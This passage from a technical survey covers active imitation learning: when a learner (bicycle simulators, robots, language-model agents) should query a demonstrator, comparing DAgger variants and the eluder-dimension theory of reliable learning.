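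Judah and colleagues tested the other two changes by varying the number of queries per round, with and without keeping old labels. On the bicycle, keeping old labels helped at every setting. When the learner kept them, fewer queries per round were always better. With one query per round, the learner matched the demonstrator after just over 50 labels. With 100 per round, its performance fell during the first round.

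This happens because the early policies crash, so their runs consist largely of falling and fallen bicycles. A learner that must ask 100 questions about each pool uses its first 100 labels on these states, and it sees only five pools in a budget of 500 labels. A learner that asks one question per round wastes only one label on the first pool, and later pools contain more useful states as its policies begin to stay upright. Cart-pole and driving, the other two tasks in this test, showed the same trends less strongly.

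This approach takes extra computing time because each label requires new policies and new simulator runs, and the demonstrator may have to wait between questions. Judah and colleagues suggest asking a batch of questions per round if several demonstrators can answer at once.

### The experiments of 2014

Judah and colleagues compared RAIL-DA with four other learners. A passive learner started at the initial state and asked at every step. Two others treated all possible states as equally likely; one chose states at random and the other chose those with the highest vote entropy. The last was confidence-based autonomy with its automatic thresholds. All of them trained logistic regression classifiers, and the demonstrators were programs or existing data sets.

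In *cart-pole*, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 5,000 steps. Averaged over 150 start states, RAIL-DA reached the demonstrator's level after 30 to 35 labels, while the passive learner came close only after 100. The demonstrator's choice depended almost entirely on which way the pole was turning. RAIL-DA's queries clustered around the point where the pole changes direction, while many of the passive learner's labels were for states far from it. The theory predicts the largest reduction in labels for rules like this one, which are close to a single threshold.

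On the *bicycle* task, again with 150 start states, RAIL-DA needed about 50 labels, roughly a twentieth of the number in one recorded ride. The two learners that treated all states as equally likely did very badly because nearly all their queries were about bicycles that had fallen or could no longer be saved from falling. Vote entropy did not help, since a committee can disagree strongly about a bicycle that has already fallen.

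The passive learner was a rather weak baseline in these two tasks, because its 100 labels covered only the first 100 steps of a single episode, and successive steps are much alike. A better comparison is a version of RAIL-DA that chose queries at random from its own pool, which resembles Li and Zhang's STAGGER, a method that queries one random state per episode. The full RAIL-DA did better than this version on every task, so the way it chose queries helped, beyond any benefit from using the learner's own runs.

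In the battle game *Wargus*, the learner controlled one of five units fighting five enemies. It trained on five maps and played on sixteen others. The passive learner improved for about 20 labels and then stalled, because it learned little from the later parts of the recorded battles. RAIL-DA and the confidence rule both kept improving and performed similarly. In the conference version, Judah and colleagues had found RAIL-DA's predecessor slightly ahead after five trials, but the lead did not last when they ran as many as twenty.

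Two further tasks used a dictionary of 2,000 words. The learner went through each word from left to right, assigning each letter a stress mark in one task and a speech sound in the other. RAIL-DA was the best method for stress. For speech sounds, it did equally well with and without density weighting.

Density also made little difference in the *driving* task, a highway similar to Chernova and Veloso's. A learner that ignored the state distribution and queried the states where its committee disagreed most did about as well as RAIL-DA, and even one that queried states uniformly at random did better than both the passive learner and the confidence rule. Judah and colleagues attribute this to labels being useful in almost any driving state, including those the demonstrator seldom visits. The learner's input is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it would hit a car in the next lane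 within a certain number of steps, so what it learns in an odd traffic pattern probably carries over to ordinary ones. The task also has no equivalent of a fall, after which no action matters. Density weighting therefore seems most valuable where a mistake can lead to a large set of states from which the learner can't recover.

The confidence rule's results varied widely. In cart-pole, the agent using it learned quickly but became confident too soon and stopped asking before it matched the demonstrator. It also stopped early in several of the stress trials. On the bicycle, it kept asking and nearly matched the demonstrator in the end, but learned only slightly faster than the passive learner.

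Judah and colleagues attribute these problems to the threshold's sensitivity to the initial labels. Chernova and Veloso had started with 300 labels, while Judah and colleagues gave each learner only the minimum. A larger initial set improved the confidence rule on every task. One possible cause, judging from the formula, is that with only a few labels, the held-back states may include no errors, which sets the threshold to zero.

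RAIL-DA can't stop too early, because it has no stopping rule and continues until the budget runs out. The figure of 30 to 35 labels comes from learning curves of the rewards, which the learner does not have access to. In practice, someone would have to choose the budget without knowing how many labels the learner needs to catch up.

### Questions with no good answer

Density weighting reduces pointless questions but does not eliminate them. The pool comes from the learner's own runs, so hopeless states can make up much of it as long as all five policies crash. If the rider answers questions about these states arbitrarily, the learner treats the answers like any other labels. Those answers are likely to contradict one another, which keeps the committee divided and leads to more questions of the same kind.

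Settles describes an earlier form of the problem. In 1992, Baum and Lang had a learner generate images of handwritten characters and ask people to identify them. Many of the images were unrecognisable blends of characters. A simulator avoids such impossible states, but it still produces possible ones that the demonstrator would never reach.

The "bad query" reply that Judah and colleagues suggest would keep arbitrary labels out of the data and mark states to avoid. In 2011, they had already used rejections to help choose later queries, but not to update the learner's policy.

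Using them for that purpose is harder, because a policy must specify an action for each state, and "avoid this state" does not name one. The mistake lies somewhere earlier in the run. If the simulator has stored the run, the learner could search for the mistake by bisection. It would ask about a state halfway back, then move later if the demonstrator answers and earlier if the demonstrator rejects the query. On a ride of 1,000 steps, about ten queries would locate the last state the demonstrator would still answer. The search assumes that the demonstrator rejects every state after the point of no return and none before it. A demonstrator who also rejects states that are merely difficult would withhold the labels the learner needs most. Chernova and Veloso's demonstrator watched the car, so it could attach its correction directly to the earlier bad choice without such a search.

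A rejected query still takes up the demonstrator's time, but a plain label count would not include it. Judah and colleagues also doubt that all answered queries take equal effort, and suggest that a person may find questions about related situations easier than the same number about unrelated ones. RAIL-DA chooses each question from a new pool, so one may concern a gentle lean at the start of a ride and the next a sharp turn near its end.

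## Query rules for neural networks, robots and language-model agents

Judah and colleagues chose their questions with committees of small classifiers that picked from a few actions. Many robots now run a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, which makes uncertainty harder to measure. A network can be confident in a state unlike anything in its training data. Its action is usually a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, so a committee can't vote on it. The spread of the members' outputs can be measured instead, but someone has to decide how much spread should trigger a query, and the right cut-off can change whenever the network is retrained.

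### Four extensions of DAgger

SafeDAgger adds a second network that predicts the learner's mistakes. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained this network in a racing simulator to predict from the camera image whether the learner's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. When it predicts a larger difference, the demonstrator takes over, and only these states need labels. Its task is easier than the learner's because it may only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one.

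*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) measures uncertainty by the variance of the actions that several networks output. The learner acts only if this variance is low and the average action is close to the demonstrator's. Checking the second condition requires a demonstrator action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, so the full rule decides who controls the robot but does not reduce the number of labels needed. The variance condition alone can serve as a query rule.

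Under SafeDAgger, control can pass back and forth every few steps. To reduce this switching, *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a second, lower threshold for handing control back. The demonstrator takes over when the predicted difference between the learner's action and the demonstrator's is large, and the learner regains control only when the actual difference is small. The learner can calculate the actual difference during a takeover because it observes the demonstrator's actions.

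*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the same group's next method, requests help in states that are either novel or risky. It measures novelty by ensemble variance and risk by training a separate network to estimate how likely the robot is to finish the task from its current state. Risk covers familiar states that leave little room for error, such as the moment before a robot slides a ring over a peg. The user sets a budget, say 1 per cent of steps, and the method keeps adjusting each threshold to the value that 1 per cent of past states exceeded.

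With two thresholds, the total share of steps that trigger a takeover can reach about 2 per cent. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered takeovers at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. The trained robot then succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either the novelty or the risk signal.

### Distance to labelled states

Firouzkouhi and colleagues object to rules based on disagreement between proposed actions, since networks can propose different actions wherever several are acceptable. Their method, CRSAIL (Conformalized Rejection Sampling for Active Imitation Learning), uses a rule that depends only on whether the learner has labels for similar states. Chernova and Veloso had similarly used the distance to the nearest labelled state. CRSAIL uses s_K(x), the distance from state x to the K-th nearest labelled state. K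 is 5 in the main experiments, so one stray label doesn't make a region count as familiar.

The method works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by cloning recorded episodes.
2. Run this policy for some episodes without asking anything, and compute s_K for each of the N states it visits.
3. Sort these N distances and set the threshold R to the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.
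4. Run the learner for a whole episode. Afterwards, query every visited state with s_K above R, add the labels to the data and retrain.
5. Repeat step 4 with the same R.

With 999 calibration states and α = 0.2, R is the 800th smallest distance. The learner finishes each episode before it asks, so nobody has to stand by to take over.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues tested CRSAIL on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The demonstrators were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each method had 25 runs per task, with initial recordings of 1,000 to 20,000 state-action pairs. The last column of the table counts queries only until the learner first earned 95 per cent of the demonstrator's reward, and its ranges cover the different recording sizes.

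| Task | CRSAIL's queries in the whole of training, as a share of DAgger's | Reduction in queries before reaching the demonstrator's level |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 3.4% | 27–94% |
| Pusher | 28.3% | 35–74% |
| Hopper | 36.7% | 18–54% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 96 per cent, comes from the first column. Training on the pendulum lasts 15,000 steps, and DAgger queries the demonstrator at every step, although it typically matches the demonstrator within the first few thousand. Much of CRSAIL's advantage therefore comes from stopping its queries once it has learned the task. This is useful, since RAIL-DA has no stopping rule, but it doesn't mean that CRSAIL learns from fewer labels.

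These counts exclude the initial recordings. On the pusher task, the learner needed about 260 queries after 1,000 recorded pairs and 246 after 20,000, so 19,000 extra recorded labels saved only about 14 queries. This fits the earlier finding that more recordings of the same kind add little.

On the hopper task, ThriftyDAgger needed about 28 per cent as many queries as DAgger and fewer than CRSAIL, but it reached the demonstrator's level in 22 of 25 runs, compared with 24 for CRSAIL. The hopper's demonstrator usually falls after a few hops, so its recordings include many states from failing runs, and a state close to labelled ones can still be one the learner should avoid. On the pusher task, ThriftyDAgger made more than twice as many queries as CRSAIL and often failed to match the demonstrator when it started from large recordings.

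### What the conformal threshold guarantees

The rule for choosing R comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of a distribution. It requires the N calibration states and the next state to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of these N + 1 states is equally probable. The next state's distance is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 distances. The probability that this distance is at most R is therefore at least 1 − α, and in that case the learner doesn't query. In the example with α = 0.2, the learner would query at most 20 per cent of new states on average.

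Training breaks this assumption because successive states in an episode resemble each other and the learner's policy changes after each episode. The set of labelled states also grows, so the distances in later episodes differ from those used in calibration. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore call the guarantee an idealised reference.

In their experiments, the query rate could be far from α. On the pendulum they set α to 0.93, which makes R so small that about 93 per cent of the calibration states count as unfamiliar, but the learner queried only about 3 per cent of the states it visited during training. On the pusher task with 1,000 recorded pairs, α = 0.5 led to queries at 11 per cent of steps, and only three of five runs matched the demonstrator. Raising α makes the learner query more often, but it can't be used to set a label budget in advance.

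Firouzkouhi and colleagues found that recalibrating R every few episodes largely removed the decline in queries, because each new threshold marks about the same share of states as unfamiliar, however well the learner knows them. They therefore calibrate R only once and let the query rate fall as labels accumulate.

The guarantee limits how often the learner asks. Even under perfect exchangeability, it does not ensure that the learner acts correctly when it doesn't ask. For example, a state near the bicycle's point of no return may be close to many labelled states but require a different action than they do. Firouzkouhi and colleagues suggest including the similarity of actions in the distance measure.

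Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, calibrate the actions themselves and keep doing so while the robot works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the learner's action and tries to make it wide enough to contain the demonstrator's. If q is the distance from the learner's action to the edge of the interval, each new label changes it to

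q + (γ/p)·(err − α),

where err is 1 if the demonstrator's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving a label at that step. With α = 0.1, one miss widens the interval as much as nine hits narrow it. The robot asks for help when the interval is wider than a threshold, which the researchers tune by hand.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run for any sequence of states, so the result holds even if the policy changes. The guarantee is weak in the short run. For errors of at most 1, a constant γ of 0.1 and p = 0.2, their bound allows the share of misses to differ from α by 0.15 after 100 steps. Their simulated task lasted at most 100 steps, and the interval restarted in every episode. They acknowledge that robots run for a limited time, and rely on the experiments to show that the method is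 useful.

The guarantee also requires p to be above zero at every step, so the demonstrator must sometimes give labels that the robot did not request. In the main experiments, this happened at 20 per cent of steps.

ConformalDAgger is designed to detect when the demonstrator's behaviour changes. In a simulated cup-moving task, the demonstrator switched to a new goal after several episodes. The share of steps with human input immediately rose from about 20 to 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger, while it stayed near 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. The extra labels helped the learner adopt the new goal faster. When the demonstrator didn't change, ConformalDAgger was no better than the older rules.

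### Diffusion and vision-language-action policies

Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on a robot arm that wiped a whiteboard using a *diffusion policy*, which refines random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements. Another common type of policy is the *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. Both can propose different movements each time for the same state, so widely varying proposals don't necessarily mean the policy is uncertain. Similar proposals can also all be wrong. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) considers the case where all of a robot's proposals fail. A separate vision-language model chooses one of the proposals or "none of the above", in which case the robot can ask for more training.

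*Diff-DAgger* (2024) bases its requests for help on how badly a diffusion policy recovers its proposed action after noise is added. Recovery tends to be worse in unfamiliar situations. In one example, a charger slipped while a robot was plugging it in. With Diff-DAgger, the robot called for help at 9.1 seconds. With ThriftyDAgger, it kept trying and called at 14.7 seconds, after it had dropped the charger. With EnsembleDAgger, it never called and ran out of time.

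*INSIGHT* (2025) works with vision-language-action models that produce movements as a series of tokens. It uses the model's uncertainty about each token, and a second network predicts from the sequence of these values when the robot needs help. Training this network requires extra labels showing when help was needed. Its predictions were most reliable with detailed labels, but coarser ones were workable.

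All these signals depend on the current policy, and the threshold may need adjusting after each round of training. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this by watching the robot's progress instead. A pretrained reward model looks at the camera images and the written task and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in either of two cases:

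- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost steadily, by at least 0.05. This catches a dropped object, for instance.
- Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend, as when the gripper keeps missing an object.

The trend is the rank correlation between progress and time, which is +1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. The correlation must be below −0.9 in the short window and below 0 in the long window. Li and colleagues chose these settings on four simulated tasks and used them unchanged on a real robot arm. Settings chosen on only one task did not transfer reliably.

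The real robot started from a pretrained vision-language-action model. In each of two training rounds, every method received the same number of demonstrator actions, so the comparison tests how useful each method's labels were. The table gives the robot's success rates without help, each from 20 attempts.

| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
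| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

In total, Reward-DAgger succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts, Diff-DAgger in 44 and ThriftyDAgger in 42, compared with 39 before training. Reward-DAgger's lead of seven successes could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that it asks for help at better times. In simulation, with the best settings for each task, it separated failing from successful runs with at least 96 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. On the real robot, the two older rules often interrupted runs that were going well.

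A rule based on progress can trigger a query only after something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues say that this limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. On the bicycle, progress would drop only after the fall had begun, too late for a label to help.

Some developers of large robot policies still let a person decide when to intervene. In one training stage of *DeMaVLA* (2026), a vision-language-action model for handling soft objects, someone watches the robot fold clothes and takes over when it fails, much as in HG-DAgger.

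### Language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns, writing an action such as a search query or a computer command, reading the result, and then writing the next action. The demonstrator is usually a larger model, and a label is the action it would take given everything that has happened so far.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) collects such a label at every turn. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that this works poorly for language-model agents, because many actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool returns its result or the task fails, and because the larger model also makes mistakes. It instead has the demonstrator correct the learner, which then continues on its own.

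*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares several ways to use limited demonstrator time. The learner first clones full demonstrations and then attempts the training tasks. The demonstrator continues each attempt from a random turn, either for a few turns or to the end, and the learner retrains with these continuations added to its data. The table gives the shortest continuations that clearly improved on the first cloned agent and did at least as well as the best agent trained on full demonstrations alone. The demonstrator time listed includes the original demonstrations.

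| Benchmark | Demonstrator turns per continuation | Accuracy compared with best cloned agent | Reduction in demonstrator cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered by searching Wikipedia) | 2 | +0.5 points | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (command-line tasks) | 3 | +5.4 points | 83% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | to the end | +1.1 points, within the margin of error | 5% |

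These continuations start at random turns, as STAGGER's queries do, so the savings come from labelling situations the learner itself reaches, not from choosing which of them to label. A selective variant that continues only failed attempts reduced demonstrator cost by 30 per cent on HotpotQA and 42 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with continuing every attempt to the end. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about half a point, but the loss nearly disappeared when the researchers discarded the last turns of long continuations. The variant needs an automatic check for failure and an environment that can return to a saved point mid-run.

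Other agents ask a stronger model for actions during a task but do not learn from its answers. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a large model chooses the action instead if the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) tests a similar rule that limits the share of steps the stronger model may handle. With a limit of 30 per cent, the success rate rose from 48 to 69 per cent. Choosing the same share of steps at random gave 60 per cent, so more than half of the improvement came from using the stronger model, regardless of which steps it handled. The paper reports that the rule's advantage over random choice is not statistically clear.

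The timing of the switch mattered more in *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026), where the stronger model takes over once and finishes the task. With a learned rule for when to switch, the system solved 159 of 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 137 when it switched at the best fixed step found in development, at similar cost. The exact step was less important, since switching at nearby steps could work as well. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves that, under some assumptions about the signals, the best rule is to switch when the agent's estimated chance of success drops below a threshold that changes over the run.

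An agent could also judge whether it needs help. In *AgentCollab* (2026), the small model judges whether its latest steps made progress. If they didn't, a large model takes over for a limited number of steps. But *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models misjudge their own accuracy and are inconsistent about when to ask for help, even within one model family. Training a model to reason explicitly about its uncertainty and the downsides of each choice largely fixed this, including in subject areas not covered in training.

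Handing difficult steps to a stronger model does not by itself make an agent more independent. An agent that needs help with 30 per cent of its actions will keep needing it at that rate unless someone trains it on the stronger model's answers.

### Labels, interruptions and attention

Someone who helps a robot has to do more than give labels. They may have to stop other work, walk over to the robot and find out what it is doing. In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues define the burden of one episode as

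B = L·C + D,

where D is the number of actions the person takes, C is the number of times control changes hands, and L is the time each change takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each have a burden of 20L + 20, because control changes hands twice per takeover. Two takeovers of ten actions have a burden of only 4L + 20. If L is 5, these come to 120 and 40, although both produce 20 labels.

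The LazyDAgger paper compares its rule with SafeDAgger's on a robot that smooths and folds fabric, using already trained policies. Over ten trials each, LazyDAgger's rule led to 21 changes of control and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger's led to 53 changes and 34 actions. LazyDAgger therefore required more labels, but less total effort if a change of control takes more than about 0.3 times as long as a human action. It also completed eight of its ten trials, while SafeDAgger completed two.

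ThriftyDAgger shifts the balance further. The table gives averages per successful training episode in the ring-and-peg task, and the trained robot's success rate.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (human decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

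ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least but used the most labels, over three times as many as LazyDAgger. Each takeover involves two changes of control. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger was less work than SafeDAgger if these two changes together take longer than about 8 actions, and less work than LazyDAgger only if they take longer than about 52. Someone who works beside the robot would probably find LazyDAgger less demanding, though the trained robot would perform worse.

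The burden formula leaves out the time a person spends watching. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, they found 33 pairs of cards on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 21 pairs and 5.1 tasks with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, and people took fewer actions than with LazyDAgger (198 against 220), but they could not play at all because they had to watch the robots constantly.

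Li and colleagues use a measure called return on human effort, which is the success rate with help divided by 1 plus the share of episodes in which the robot receives help. A robot that always receives help and always succeeds scores 0.5, the same as one that never receives help and succeeds half the time. The measure ignores how long the help lasts. Nobody took over in the real-robot tests, so those scores also depend on a person's judgement of whether a demonstrator could still have rescued each run. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which automates requests for help on seven physical tasks, instead reports the recorded time under human control.

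The time a person spends in control is also an imperfect measure of their effort. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined people's steering commands with those of a vision-language-action model in a study with 14 participants. On the physical robot, reported workload fell by 28 per cent, although participants had to intervene only 45 per cent of the time. The robot was not learning, but people who answer a robot's requests during training may experience something similar.

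Interrupting a language-model demonstrator also adds overhead, because it has to read the whole history of a run before it can give its first action. It can reuse most of that work for the next few actions. On the command-line tasks in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, using three turns per continuation instead of one raised the total demonstrator cost by only 11 per cent and accuracy by almost 8 points. Theorems that count every label equally leave out this difference, so they overstate the case for scattered single questions.

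CRSAIL reduces interruptions by saving its questions until the end of an episode. A person could then answer them all in one sitting, but might give worse labels when not controlling the robot, as Kelly and colleagues suspected their driver did. CRSAIL's tests couldn't show whether this happens, because the demonstrators were all programs, whose answers don't depend on who is in control.

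## Acting without asking only when the answer is settled

None of the query rules for robots and language models guarantees that the learner is right when it doesn't ask, because a confident network or a unanimous committee can still be wrong. In a separate line of theory, the learner may act alone only where its action is certain to match the demonstrator's, and researchers work out how many labels it needs under that rule.

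### "Knows what it knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) applies this requirement to prediction in general. In its example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network from start to finish, looking for the path with the lowest cost among three. The cost of each edge is a weighted sum of three features. The agent knows the features but not the weights. It first takes the path with the fewest edges, which has a total cost of 13. Ordinary regression may then settle on three equal weights, which fit everything the agent has seen and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths. The agent then keeps taking the first path forever, although one of the others has a cost of 12.

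A more careful agent works out which costs its data determine. If the features of a new edge are a combination of features it has already seen, it can calculate the cost. One edge on the cheapest path has features that are not such a combination, so its cost could be anything, and the agent has a reason to try it. With d features, the agent can run into at most d such edges, because each one adds an independent piece of information about the weights.

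The general framework is called KWIK. An adversary picks a target function from a known class and presents inputs one at a time, in any order. For each input, the learner either gives an output within ε of the correct one or answers "I don't know", and only in the second case does it see the correct output (or a noisy version of it). A run fails if any output is off by more than ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a limit that depends on the class, ε and δ. The framework assumes nothing about how the inputs are chosen, so it suits imitation, where the learner's own actions affect which states it meets next.

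For a finite class without noise, the learner can track the version space, the set of functions consistent with every label so far. It predicts when all these functions agree and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The label it then receives eliminates at least one function, so a class of |H| functions produces at most |H| − 1 don't-knows. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten regulars can form 1,024 different groups but only 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner can predict fights without error after at most 89 don't-knows.

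If the target could be in any of several classes, the learner can run one KWIK learner for each class. It outputs "I don't know" when any of them does or when two of them disagree, and it drops any that turns out to be wrong. The total number of "I don't know" outputs is at most the sum of the separate learners' limits, plus one less than the number of classes.

In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues connected the framework to learning from a demonstrator. But their demonstrator supplies whole runs with rewards, so the learner does not request individual labels.

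### Reliable apprenticeship learning

In *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*, Hanneke and colleagues apply the same requirement to individual labels. The learner acts in an unknown Markov decision process, is given a policy class that contains the correct policy, and can ask the demonstrator for the correct action in its current state. It is *reliable* if every action it takes without asking is guaranteed to be correct.

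When two surviving policies choose different actions, either could be correct, so a reliable learner has to ask. The best rule is therefore to act alone exactly when all surviving policies agree, as in the version-space method for simulated episodes.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the smallest possible number of queries is given precisely by the eluder dimension of the policy class. Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, defines it as the largest number e for which there are states x₁, …, x_e and a policy π such that, for every i, some policy πᵢ in the class

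- differs from π on xᵢ, and
- agrees with π on all the earlier states x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁.

The labels the learner has already seen along such a sequence never determine the next one. The star number is defined the same way, except that πᵢ must also agree with π on the later states. This condition is stricter, so the star number is never larger than the eluder dimension.

Both halves of the result follow quickly from the definition. One half is that the rule never asks more than e times. Whenever it asks about a state, at least one surviving policy disagrees with the demonstrator there. Because that policy has survived, it agrees with the demonstrator on every state queried before. The queried states therefore form a sequence of the kind in the definition, which has at most e members.

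For the other half, take a sequence of length e and an environment that passes through its states in order, whatever the learner does. The demonstrator follows π. When the learner reaches xᵢ, the labels it has seen fit πᵢ just as well as π. Any action it took without asking would be wrong under one of these two policies, so a reliable learner has to ask at all e states.

The learner always takes the demonstrator's action, whether it asks for that action or infers it, so its regret is zero from the first step. It makes at most e queries, however long it runs. Li, Littman and Walsh had asked whether some "dimension" of a class could determine its number of don't-knows. For noise-free labels with a finite set of possible answers, the same argument shows that the eluder dimension does.

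### A gauge that only rises

Suppose a pump fills a tank, and a gauge shows the pressure rising from 1 to 1,000, one whole level at a time. The demonstrator lets the pump run while the gauge is below some level c and switches it off at c. The learner is given this rule but not the value of c, which may be any of the 1,000 levels or lie above the top of the gauge, in which case the demonstrator never switches the pump off. The class has 1,001 policies and, like the lean thresholds, a VC dimension of 1.

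At level 1, the learner has to ask, because c could be 1. The demonstrator answers "keep running", which rules out a single policy. At level 2, c could be 2, so the learner asks again. If c is 700, it asks 700 times before the first "switch off" and never afterwards. If the demonstrator never switches the pump off, it asks at all 1,000 levels. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this example, in which thresholds on n points have eluder dimension n but star number 2.

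The learner asks so often because it cannot choose the order in which it sees the levels. If it could, it would begin at 500 and find c by bisection. In a simulator, it could let the gauge rise to the top without asking and then bisect among the levels it had seen. At a real tank, it has to decide what to do at 499 lower levels before it can ask about level 500.

The number of queries also depends on whether the learner may make mistakes. Suppose mistakes are allowed, and the learner must predict every label and always sees the correct one afterwards. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes the best learner then makes in the worst case, over all orders of the states and all demonstrators in the class. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree in which each fork has a state, its two branches have different actions, and every path from root to leaf matches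 some policy in the class.

For the gauge, the worst-case number of mistakes is nine. If the learner predicts with the majority of the surviving policies, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so nine mistakes reduce the original 1,001 to one. An adversary can force nine mistakes by repeatedly presenting a level near the middle of the remaining range and choosing the answer that contradicts the learner.

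| What the learner may do | Worst case for the gauge, unless stated |
|---|---|
| Choose the levels itself | 10 queries |
| Meet the levels in random order, never err | about 14 queries on average |
| Meet the levels in any order, err, see every label | 9 mistakes |
| Meet the levels in any order, never err | 1,000 queries |

The difference can be far larger in other classes. Suppose the demonstrator acts only when certain yes-or-no conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which of 40 conditions matter. According to Li, Littman and Walsh, a learner that guesses "don't act" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes. A learner that must never make a mistake can need to answer "don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

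### Infinite policy classes

Hanneke shows that the eluder dimension of a class of two-action policies lies between log₂|Π| and |Π| − 1, where |Π| is the number of policies. With 1,000 policies, it is between 10 and 999. For an infinite class, it is infinite.

The proof starts with a state on which some of the policies disagree. One of the two possible labels leaves infinitely many policies, so suppose the demonstrator gives that label. Those policies must still disagree on another state, so the same step can be repeated forever.

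Lean thresholds, which were the easiest class for CAL, are an example. Suppose the demonstrator switches at 2 degrees and the environment presents leans of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each lean is larger than all the earlier ones, so the earlier labels don't settle its label, and a reliable learner keeps asking. If the sensor measures to a thousandth of a degree over a range of 10 degrees, there are about 10,000 distinguishable thresholds, so the number of queries is finite but still impractical in the worst case.

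Such environments are unusual. When episodes are independent, the star number limits the expected number of queries, and the version-space method needed only about 1,500 labels in the earlier example. The eluder dimension matters when the order of the states can't be guaranteed. A pressure that only rises, a battery that only drains or a machine that slowly wears out would produce something like the bad order.

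A learner can also ignore small differences. Many policies choose an action by comparing real-valued scores, and one version of the eluder dimension for scores counts only differences larger than ε. This dimension is of order d for linear functions of d variables with bounded weights, even though there are infinitely many such functions. Hanneke proves that the dimension is finite for every ε exactly when, for every accuracy, finitely many functions can approximate the whole class to that accuracy in all states.

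### Demonstrators who sometimes answer wrongly

A reliable learner discards a policy after one contradictory label, so a single mistake by the demonstrator can eliminate the correct policy. Hanneke and colleagues therefore also analyse noisy answers, under two conditions from the theory of classification. Both conditions concern the margin, which is the difference in probability between the demonstrator's most probable answer and the second most probable. With two actions, a demonstrator who is right 90 per cent of the time in some state has a margin of 0.8 there.

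Under *Massart noise*, the margin is at least some fixed m > 0 in every state. If the learner can repeat a question and get an independent answer each time, it can take a majority vote. By a standard bound, the majority of k answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−km²/2). For all 1,000 votes on the gauge to be right with probability 99 per cent, the learner needs about 36 answers per level if m is 0.8, and 576 if m is 0.2, for a total of 36,000 or 576,000 labels instead of 1,000. The guarantee still holds only with high probability, because no finite number of noisy answers gives certainty.

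Repeating a question works only if the demonstrator's errors are independent. Someone who misreads a situation will probably misread it again if asked the same question ten seconds later.

*Tsybakov noise* allows margins arbitrarily close to zero but limits how common they are. For states drawn from a fixed distribution, the usual condition is that a margin of at most ε has probability at most c·ε^ρ, for constants c and ρ. With c = 1 and ρ = 2, at most 1 per cent of states have a margin below 0.1. A larger ρ makes states with small margins rarer. The number of repetitions needed in a state grows like 1/margin², so no fixed number is enough in every state.

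For both kinds of noise, Hanneke and colleagues give a reliable learner that makes close to the minimum number of queries. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of queries depend on the noise condition and the eluder dimension.

### Asking when the margin is smaller than the uncertainty

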